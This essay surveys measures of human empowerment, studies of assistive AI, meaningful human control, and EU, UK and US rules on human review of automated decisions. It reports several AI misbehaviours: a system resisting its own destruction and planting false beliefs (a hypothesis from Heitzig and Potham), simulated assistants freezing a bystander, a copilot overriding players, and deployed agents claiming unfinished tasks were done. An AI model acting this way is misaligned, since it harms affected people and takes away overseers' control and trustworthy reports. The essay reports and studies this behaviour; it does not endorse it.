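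The exponent makes the measure favour reliable options. If it were 1, a person with two goals they were certain to achieve and a person with four goals that each had a 50% chance of success would both have 1 bit. With an exponent of 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has 0.

The three measures respond differently to the ways an operator can lose agency. In the following cases, the operator starts with four distinct results available, each a possible goal.

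| Operator's situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each result equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always accepts the same recommendation, but could attain the other three | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Always accepts it, and would attain each of the others only half the time if she tried | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Can attain only the recommended result | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

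Of these measures, only individual power distinguishes the operator who is content with the recommendations from the one who has lost the skill to work without them. Measuring it requires knowing how often she would succeed without them, and her record of accepting every recommendation doesn't show this. An employer could find out by occasionally having her work without the system.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. Suppose a courier is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. With four options, she gets what she wants 77 per cent of the time and her power is about 1.24 bits. With nine, her success rate falls to 56 per cent but her power peaks at 1.47 bits. With twenty, her power falls back to about 1.25 bits. A system that maximised empowerment instead would give her as many options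 as possible.

The objection to counting still partly applies. Heitzig and Potham give every goal the same weight, so ten bad results count for more than two good ones if somebody lists all ten as goals. They chose equal weights so that an AI system wouldn't rely on guesses about what a particular person wants. This leaves the judgement about quality to whoever writes the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for increasing this kind of power could exploit the choice of list.

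### Assistants trained to increase empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried using empowerment to train an assistant, a method they called "assistance via empowerment" (*AvE*). Most assistants at the time were designed to infer what a person wanted and help her get it, which fails if the inference is wrong. Du and colleagues instead added a term to the assistant's reward for leaving the person with more control, much like the agency term that Mitelut and colleagues later proposed.

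The first test of the method used a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When an assistant inferred her goal from a list of two that included the real one, it always succeeded, and she took 2.57 steps on average. When her real goal was missing from the list, it succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The empowerment assistant, which worked without inferring her goal, always succeeded, but she took 4.8 steps on average.

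Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could alter their commands but wasn't told where the site was. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on the extra term and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the first copilot and 17 per cent with the second.

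It is less clear that the players gained control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. When Du and colleagues gave the extra term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing landing.

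Part of the explanation may be how the study measured empowerment. Calculating it exactly was too slow for a live game, so the study ran ten random simulations from each position and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. This score describes the craft, which the player and the copilot steer together, so it can rise even when the player does less of the steering. The study is good evidence that the extra term helped people land, but weak evidence that it preserved their agency.

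### When helping one person takes choices from another

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this "bystander disempowerment" and gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team unable to arrange their own work.

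One way to measure whether a trained assistant disempowers a bystander is to add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later moments less weight. This total is calculated once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same environment. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the total is lower with it than with the reference assistant.

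Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of an assistant's actions increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, and the bystander loses more as a result than she gains elsewhere, she ends up disempowered. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that a shared space with opportunities for harm isn't enough to disempower her. The outcome depends on how often the assistant takes those opportunities.

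Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated 5 × 5 grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and received a new one whenever they arrived. The assistant learned to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal, and its training ignored the bystander. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The assistant disempowered the bystander in the following share of layouts.

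| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest figures come from assistants with the same abilities but different objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise, and froze her to remove that noise. The other assistant already assumed that she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her. More ability didn't always make things worse, because an assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

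Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment partly because Yang and colleagues compared the assistant with one that acts at random, which may free a trapped bystander by accident. If they had compared it with having no assistant, leaving her there would not have counted as a loss. The percentages also count layouts and don't measure how much influence the bystander lost in each.

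One remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Using the sum also allows the assistant to reduce one person's empowerment as long as it raises the other's by at least as much.

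Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power is designed to prevent such trades. For a group of people with individual powers $I_h$, the combined score is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the score protects the people with the least power. Take $\xi = 1$ and two people with 2 bits each. The sum is $\frac14+\frac14$, and the score is 1. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, the total power is the same, but the score falls to about −0.09. No further increase for the powerful person can make up the loss, because even with unlimited power for him the score only approaches 0.

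They chose this strong aversion to inequality because they mainly worry that AI systems will disempower people, and a formula that added everyone's power together would let a system disempower a few people to benefit others. They accept that the aversion may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights. They expect that a system following their full objective would usually stop people from destroying it, because people rely on its help. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to attain.

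### From small simulations to a real workplace

Heitzig and Potham derived the resistance to being destroyed from a toy model. They offer the point about false beliefs only as a hypothesis, without formal analysis, and they haven't tested either on people. Yang and colleagues' bystanders are path-planning programs that never adapt to being blocked. Du and colleagues studied real people, but in a game and with a rough substitute for empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, cite earlier experiments in which people found low-empowerment situations frustrating and performed better in high-empowerment ones. This suggests the measure is related to something people care about, but those experiments also used simple control tasks.

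The choice of measure can change which situation ranks best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each, and compared empowerment with goal revelation, their term for how much the outcome reveals about what the person was trying to achieve. The two scores tended to rise and fall together, but the same situation scored highest on both in only 58 per cent of the environments. The simulation had no irrelevant switches or other traps, so agreement could be much lower elsewhere.

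Applying any of these measures to a depot would require a model of how couriers behave. To measure empowerment, an analyst needs to know what would happen if a courier did things she may never have done. Measuring individual power also requires a list of goals and her chance of attaining each. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in such models could lead to wishful thinking, in which a system overestimates people's power. If the model wrongly assumes that a courier would notice a bad route and change it, her power will look higher than it is.

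Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a calculation that needs less modelling. It uses how often people achieve their aims and how often they would do so by chance. Suppose couriers have four equally common aims, such as finishing early or finishing near home, and each day's route satisfies exactly one of them. By chance, a courier would achieve her aim on 25 per cent of days. If she achieves it on 90 per cent, the outcome reveals at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits about her aim, so it still affects what happens. At 25 per cent, the minimum is zero bits, so the calculation does not establish that her aim has any effect.

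The figure can mislead if read alone. A courier who never achieved her aim would still score about 0.42 bits, because the outcome would rule out one of the four possible aims. Someone must also record what each courier was trying to do, which a log of completed stops doesn't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues haven't tried the calculation on a deployed system, and they advise against training a system to raise its own score, since that would corrupt the measurement. None of the studies described here validates a measure for a workplace or a public service. Researchers studying AI assistants have instead looked for signs of lost agency in chat logs, where people sometimes state what they want.

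## What meaningful human control requires, and the doubts about it

Measures such as empowerment describe how much influence a person can have, but not how much she should have or who should answer for the result. The standard usually proposed for these questions is meaningful human control, which requires people to have real influence over what an automated system does and to be responsible for it.

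The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Article 36 wanted humans, not computers, to stay in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore to be morally responsible for them. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that people now use it in many other contexts. On his account, the purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which no one is morally responsible for what a system does.

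Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control, since a person who reflexively presses a button whenever a light comes on is also in the loop. There is still no universally accepted definition of what would guarantee it.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In their theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help someone fails the first test, because he sees the reason to go but can't act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to a whole system, including the machine, its users and the organisation around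 them.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match. Good results alone do not satisfy this condition. In one of their examples, software learns to tell photographs of wolves from huskies without error, but only because the wolf pictures have snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

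The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose a council receives 200 applications for emergency housing each week. Software ranks them, a caseworker approves the list, and her colleagues open the files from the top down. The council wants the people in most danger to come first. To test tracking, someone could add to an application that the heating has failed and there is a newborn in the home. If the application doesn't move up, the ranking isn't tracking danger. This could happen if the software had learned to predict how much each applicant will cost the council. Such software might rank most people sensibly and still miss those who are in danger but have never asked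 for help before.

A system can pass the tracking test but fail the tracing test. Suppose the list responds to danger just as the council wants, but will stop doing so if the council changes its application form. The vendor's engineers know this, but regard the use of the software as the council's business. The caseworker accepts responsibility for the list, but doesn't know about the weakness. No single person both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility, so tracing fails even while the list is working well.

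The reverse can also happen. A manager who has tested the software knows it overlooks dangers that applicants mention only in their letters. She uses it anyway because of the backlog, and accepts that she will have to answer for the consequences. The tracing condition is met, but the ranking fails to track the reason that matters most.

These verdicts depend on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. They say the attack meets both conditions because the weapon serves her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. By the same logic, a bad ranking could track the manager's reasons perfectly if the manager cared only about clearing the backlog cheaply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system, but not sufficient.

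Veluwenkamp would require the system to track reasons that really count in favour of an action, whatever the person in charge cares about. That rules out the careless manager, but everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, so a system that tracks this reason could be under anybody's control or nobody's. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the relevant reasons come with a role. The manager has duties to applicants because she runs the housing office. Their answer works only where somebody clearly holds such a role.

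### What the person checking needs

Neither condition mentions the caseworker's approval. A system can meet both without her, or fail both while she approves every list. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) propose four more practical properties, which engineers and organisations can design for:

- People have stated in which morally significant situations the system may operate. The council might let the ranking set the order of interviews but not reject anyone.
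- The people and the software have compatible representations of the situation. "Urgent" has to mean the same to the caseworker as it does in the ranking.
- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the system does to the actions of people who know they are responsible, such as whoever chose the factors in the ranking.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the human overseer. They take the overseer's main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective only if they have causal power, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions.

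Causal power means the caseworker can change something that matters. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button. If she can drag an applicant to the top of the list, but an overnight update restores the computed order, her changes achieve nothing and her empowerment over the list is zero.

She also needs to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She can't learn this from a page of names and scores. She might learn it from the files, but at five minutes each she would need almost 17 hours to read all 200. If the council gives her an hour, she can read 12.

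Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The fault then lies in the job, even if she is conscientious. Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk. A caseworker whose manager judges her on how fast she clears lists may mainly want to finish them.

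Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible. So when a caseworker is ineffective because she lacks any of them, her responsibility for the outcome is also doubtful. An employer who denies her the time or authority to change the list therefore can't fairly treat her signature as accepting responsibility for it.

### The case against relying on a human check

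Green (2022) doubts that oversight policies can work as intended. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they called for limits on fully automated decisions and stressed human discretion. He objects that such policies require people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and training them or showing them the software's confidence has had inconsistent results. Bainbridge's irony applies too, because organisations often buy such software to outperform the staff who check it.

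Green's other objection is that a human check can make a flawed tool look acceptable. A council might be unable to defend a ranking that misses one dangerous case in ten, but feel able to buy it because a caseworker approves the list. Nobody then has to show that the ranking is good enough, or that the caseworker catches what it misses. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a tool before anyone relies on them to do it. This seems hard to argue with, because it leaves open whether human checks work and only puts the burden of proof on those who claim they do.

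Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that improving the software can make human checking worse. Their "control problem" is that people become complacent about a system that is reliable most of the time, and so stop looking for its mistakes. In an invented example, an old ranking tool is wrong about 10 per cent of applications, but staff distrust it and catch eight in ten of its errors, so 2 per cent of applications are still ranked wrongly. A new tool is wrong about only 4 per cent, but staff trust it and catch only three in ten errors, so 2.8 per cent are still ranked wrongly. If staff stopped checking altogether, the new tool would need an error rate below 2 per cent to do better than the old tool with staff checking it.

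Zerilli and colleagues conclude that organisations should generally not use decision tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people. One exception is a visibly imperfect tool that draws on information people lack. Its users are less likely to trust it blindly, though Zerilli and colleagues still urge great caution. They also recommend dividing up a decision so that software handles only the parts it does extremely well and people have real work to do on the rest.

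Their example is a system that New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to introduce in 2018. The agency handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. The software would accept simple claims and pass the others to staff. It could not decline a claim, so no injured person would lose one because of the software alone, though a mistaken acceptance would cost the agency money. This solution doesn't transfer to the housing list, where moving one applicant up moves others down.

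The threshold is less clear than it sounds, because Zerilli and colleagues treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as the same standard. They cite software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for a group of legal experts. The software was more accurate than the experts but still wrong a quarter of the time. An organisation that used it without checking its predictions might do better than before but miss many errors that an attentive person could have caught.

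Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest a machine can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. If an applicant in position 180 dies before anyone opens her file, the council can point to the caseworker who approved the list. Her signature appears to be the link to a responsible person that tracing requires, but she may have known nothing about how the ranking worked and had no time to find out. Requiring a human in the loop can therefore make responsibility harder to locate, because an inquiry may stop once it has found someone to blame.

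### Control by designers, and other reasons to keep a person

These objections are strongest against control by a single person who checks outputs one by one, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required. On their account, a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and people can make control easier by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road without cyclists. Similarly, the council could require staff to see any household without heating the same day, whatever its rank. This would protect such households without relying on the caseworker to notice them.

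*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes at least three layers of oversight. In the housing office, the caseworker would correct individual rankings as they appear. An analyst would look for patterns over weeks or months and could have the software retrained, and a compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. The analyst might discover that people with no previous contact with the council consistently rank too low, which nobody could learn from one list, but the discovery would come too late for some of them. More layers also give each person more reason to think that someone else is responsible, so tracing could become harder.

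People can also make more accurate decisions when they have less freedom to choose. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this has led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from every possible answer. The method answers part of Green's objection, but it does so by limiting the person's options. Anyone who wants human control for the sake of agency as well as accuracy has to decide whether the added accuracy justifies the loss of choice.

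Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and being someone who can be held accountable. Even if caseworkers rarely catch bad rankings, they may still be able to listen to an applicant or explain why she has to wait.

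But each purpose calls for different powers. A caseworker who gives explanations needs to know the real reasons for the ranking, while one who hears appeals needs the authority to change it. An organisation that says only that it has a human in the loop hasn't said which of these she can do. Dignity may be the easiest purpose to claim without achieving. A conversation with a sympathetic person who can't change anything may be better than an automated letter, but some applicants would find it more insulting.

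### The people on the list

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person it affects. In the housing office, the questions so far have mostly concerned what the caseworker knows, can do and must answer for. Ji would also ask whether the applicants, who may not know that a ranking exists, have room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Even if the caseworker met all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the applicants could remain as powerless as before.

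Telling applicants how to improve their position would not fully answer the objection. Research on "recourse" is about what a person would have to change to get a better result from a system. Ji points out that such research usually takes the system's target as given. If the software measures need by predicted cost, an applicant may learn how to get a higher score without being able to argue that cost is the wrong measure. Ji also calls for "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging what alternatives people lost when a path chosen with AI fails, and repairing that loss.

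The criticism applies fairly to Sterz and colleagues, who define effectiveness by what the person checking can do, even though that person's role is to protect others. It applies less well to Baum and colleagues, who hold that affected people are entitled to demand an answer. Ji's argument is conceptual, and Ji does not estimate how often people lose this kind of influence. Ji also mainly discusses large, often irreversible choices such as a career, where people may still be working out what they want. Someone who needs housing this week usually knows what she wants, so her difficulty is getting anyone to listen.

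### Systems that act over many steps

Checking outputs becomes harder still when a system takes a long series of actions itself. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. If she approves every action, the agent saves her little time. If she reviews only summaries, she may not notice a problem until it has done damage.

They extend tracking to this case with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. A proximal reason bears on one action, such as declining a meeting because the slot is taken. A distal reason is a broader plan, value or duty, such as the leader's commitment to her students. There might be a good reason for every meeting the agent declines, yet over a week it might turn away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. It would then track the proximal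 reasons but not the distal one.

The same could happen with the housing list. Suppose that each week, applicants who need an interpreter rank slightly too low to be seen. The caseworker could defend each week's list and never notice that this group is always left waiting.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the task, what the agent may and may not do, the wider considerations it must respect, and when it must hand a decision back. After the agent has taken many actions, she reviews the results and revises the agenda. The research leader might realise only from a week of declined meetings that she should have given students priority.

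They also argue that she remains answerable for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, in the sense that she owes an explanation, not that she deserves blame. The provider must answer too if the software didn't follow a reasonable agenda. The distinction between explaining and taking the blame is sound in principle but may not last in a workplace. An employee who must repeatedly account for an agent's failures could end up in Elish's crumple zone anyway.

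Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, with people completing the paperwork but changing nothing. They claim only that their framework makes the illusion easier to detect. Inspection also depends on accurate records, and they cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing tasks they hadn't. They say an agent shouldn't be deployed until its actions can be inspected and corrected. Their account is philosophical and covers one person supervising one or more agents. They don't test whether people could keep up with the work.

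### What would show that control is meaningful

A reviewer, a stop button or a signed approval is weak evidence of control. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a preprint, treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard but warns that, as currently conceived, it risks remaining an illusion. Gaube and colleagues suggest the more demanding test of whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe.

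The override rate can't show this. Suppose the housing software labels 1,000 applications as urgent or not urgent and gets 100 wrong. One caseworker reverses 45 wrong labels and 15 right ones, which leaves 70 errors. Another reverses 15 wrong labels and 45 right ones, which leaves 130. Both have an override rate of 6 per cent, but the second has left more errors than if nobody had checked. To tell them apart, the council could plant errors in some lists and count how many each caseworker finds, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. Zerilli and colleagues think such "catch trials" may also keep people alert, so a caseworker who expects them may do better than she would in ordinary work.

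Other parts of control need their own tests. The council can change one fact in an application and check whether the ranking changes only when that fact is relevant. It can follow the caseworker's corrections to see whether her colleagues open those files earlier. To test tracing, it can ask the people it names as responsible to predict how the software will treat unusual cases and to say what they would have to answer for. If the vendor and the council each say the other is responsible, the council has found a responsibility gap before anyone is harmed.

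Applicants can provide evidence too. The council could ask how many of them knew about the ranking, how many challenged it and how often a challenge changed the order. If no challenge succeeds, the ranking may be excellent or the appeals may be useless. An independent reviewer could help the council tell which by re-examining a random sample of the failed challenges.

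## What the law asks of the human who reviews a decision

Laws on automated decisions mix three separate duties. A duty of presence requires that a person take part in the decision. A duty of ability requires that the person have the knowledge, time and authority to change it. A duty of effectiveness requires that the person's involvement lead to fewer wrong decisions. A caseworker who signs a list of 200 names is present. If she can reorder the list, she has some ability to intervene, but her review is effective only if she finds a fair share of the mistakes. A council could test this by planting errors in its lists and seeing whether caseworkers catch them, but most laws don't require that much.

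### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm TLT's note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

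Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank that has an employee approve every refusal can claim that a person decided and the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. They said that routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

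The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed the gap further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets. It argued that the bank had made the decision to refuse her. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

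Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, sets out two arguments behind this. The factual argument is that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to the German court that referred the case. The other is that treating the bank as the only decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but OQ could not then have claimed this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have it.

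A formal sign-off doesn't settle whether a person made the decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, bank staff may have been involved, but they were following the scores. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position must qualify for one of the article's exceptions before it produces the score.

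The judgment gives no figure for "strongly". If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants and another refuses 60, the score very probably is the decision at the first bank, but the second case is unclear. The test also measures how often staff follow the score, not whether they think about it. A bank that wanted to avoid Article 22 could have its employees reverse some refusals at random, which would weaken the link between score and outcome without improving any decisions.

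The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If a vendor ranks applicants for emergency housing and staff open the files strictly in that order, the vendor may be making the decisions itself. The order of a courier's stops is different because it rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect on her. But a score for how closely she followed the route could, if her manager relies on it to decide whom to dismiss.

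### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". This puts into statute what EU law leaves to guidelines and judges. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. They have the same power under the matching rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), whose current version came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

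The Act also relaxes the UK's rules on solely automated significant decisions. EU law prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, while UK law now allows most of them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

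LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and a law firm, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something organisations must provide. This can have a perverse result. If software refuses a woman's benefit claim and nobody looks at it, she is entitled to ask a person to reconsider. If a caseworker glances at the claim for ten seconds before signing the refusal, and that counts as meaningful involvement, she loses the right to human intervention under these rules, although the review was nearly worthless. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that other data protection duties, and rules for public bodies, will often still apply. They say that review must be timely, meaningful and competent. This is sensible advice, but a regulator or court will have to decide how much of it the statute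 requires.

Some American agencies use a similar test. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. That rule alone requires only that a human be involved. The department separately requires human oversight wherever an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, which is closer to the idea of drawing strongly on a score. But a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including these prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

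### What an overseer must be able to do under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 says much more about ability. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
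- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs, but neither addresses her motives or limits how many cases she may be asked to check in an hour.

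On automation bias, the law requires only that the overseer be in a position to remain aware of the tendency, and a provider might argue that a warning in the manual achieves this. Experiments can test whether such awareness helps people resist wrong advice.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are some of the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

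The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure should lie in between.

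These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that year, known as the omnibus, postponed them. Systems used in listed fields such as employment, credit, public benefits and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

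The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers only some of the software used to manage workers. It includes software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and software that monitors and evaluates their performance. It probably includes a system that scores couriers on how closely they follow an app's route, but not the app itself if it orders stops only by distance and deadline. The Act could therefore require human oversight of a courier's score but not of the route used to calculate it.

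### Human review for platform workers

A more specific law, the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), covers couriers who find work through apps. It requires that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes this as a ban on firing by algorithm.

The directive also requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection is unusual, and it addresses a concern of Sterz and colleagues, because an overseer who fears for her job has a reason not to override the software.

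A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and can then request a review. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

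The directive also requires national law to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count among those facts, and that a carefully drafted self-employment contract counts for little if the app is effectively managing the worker. The fewer real choices an app leaves her, the stronger her claim to be an employee. A platform might respond by giving couriers more freedom, or by adding options that look like freedom but that few couriers can afford to use.

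EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count cited in the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026). About ten others had completed consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft.

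A directive binds governments, so a courier in Germany generally can't enforce these duties against a private platform until German law includes them. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. Even a law passed on time may not help workers much. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protections in other sectors.

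### Human judgement and human control over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. According to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A presidential memo of June 2026 ordered an update to account for advances in AI. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

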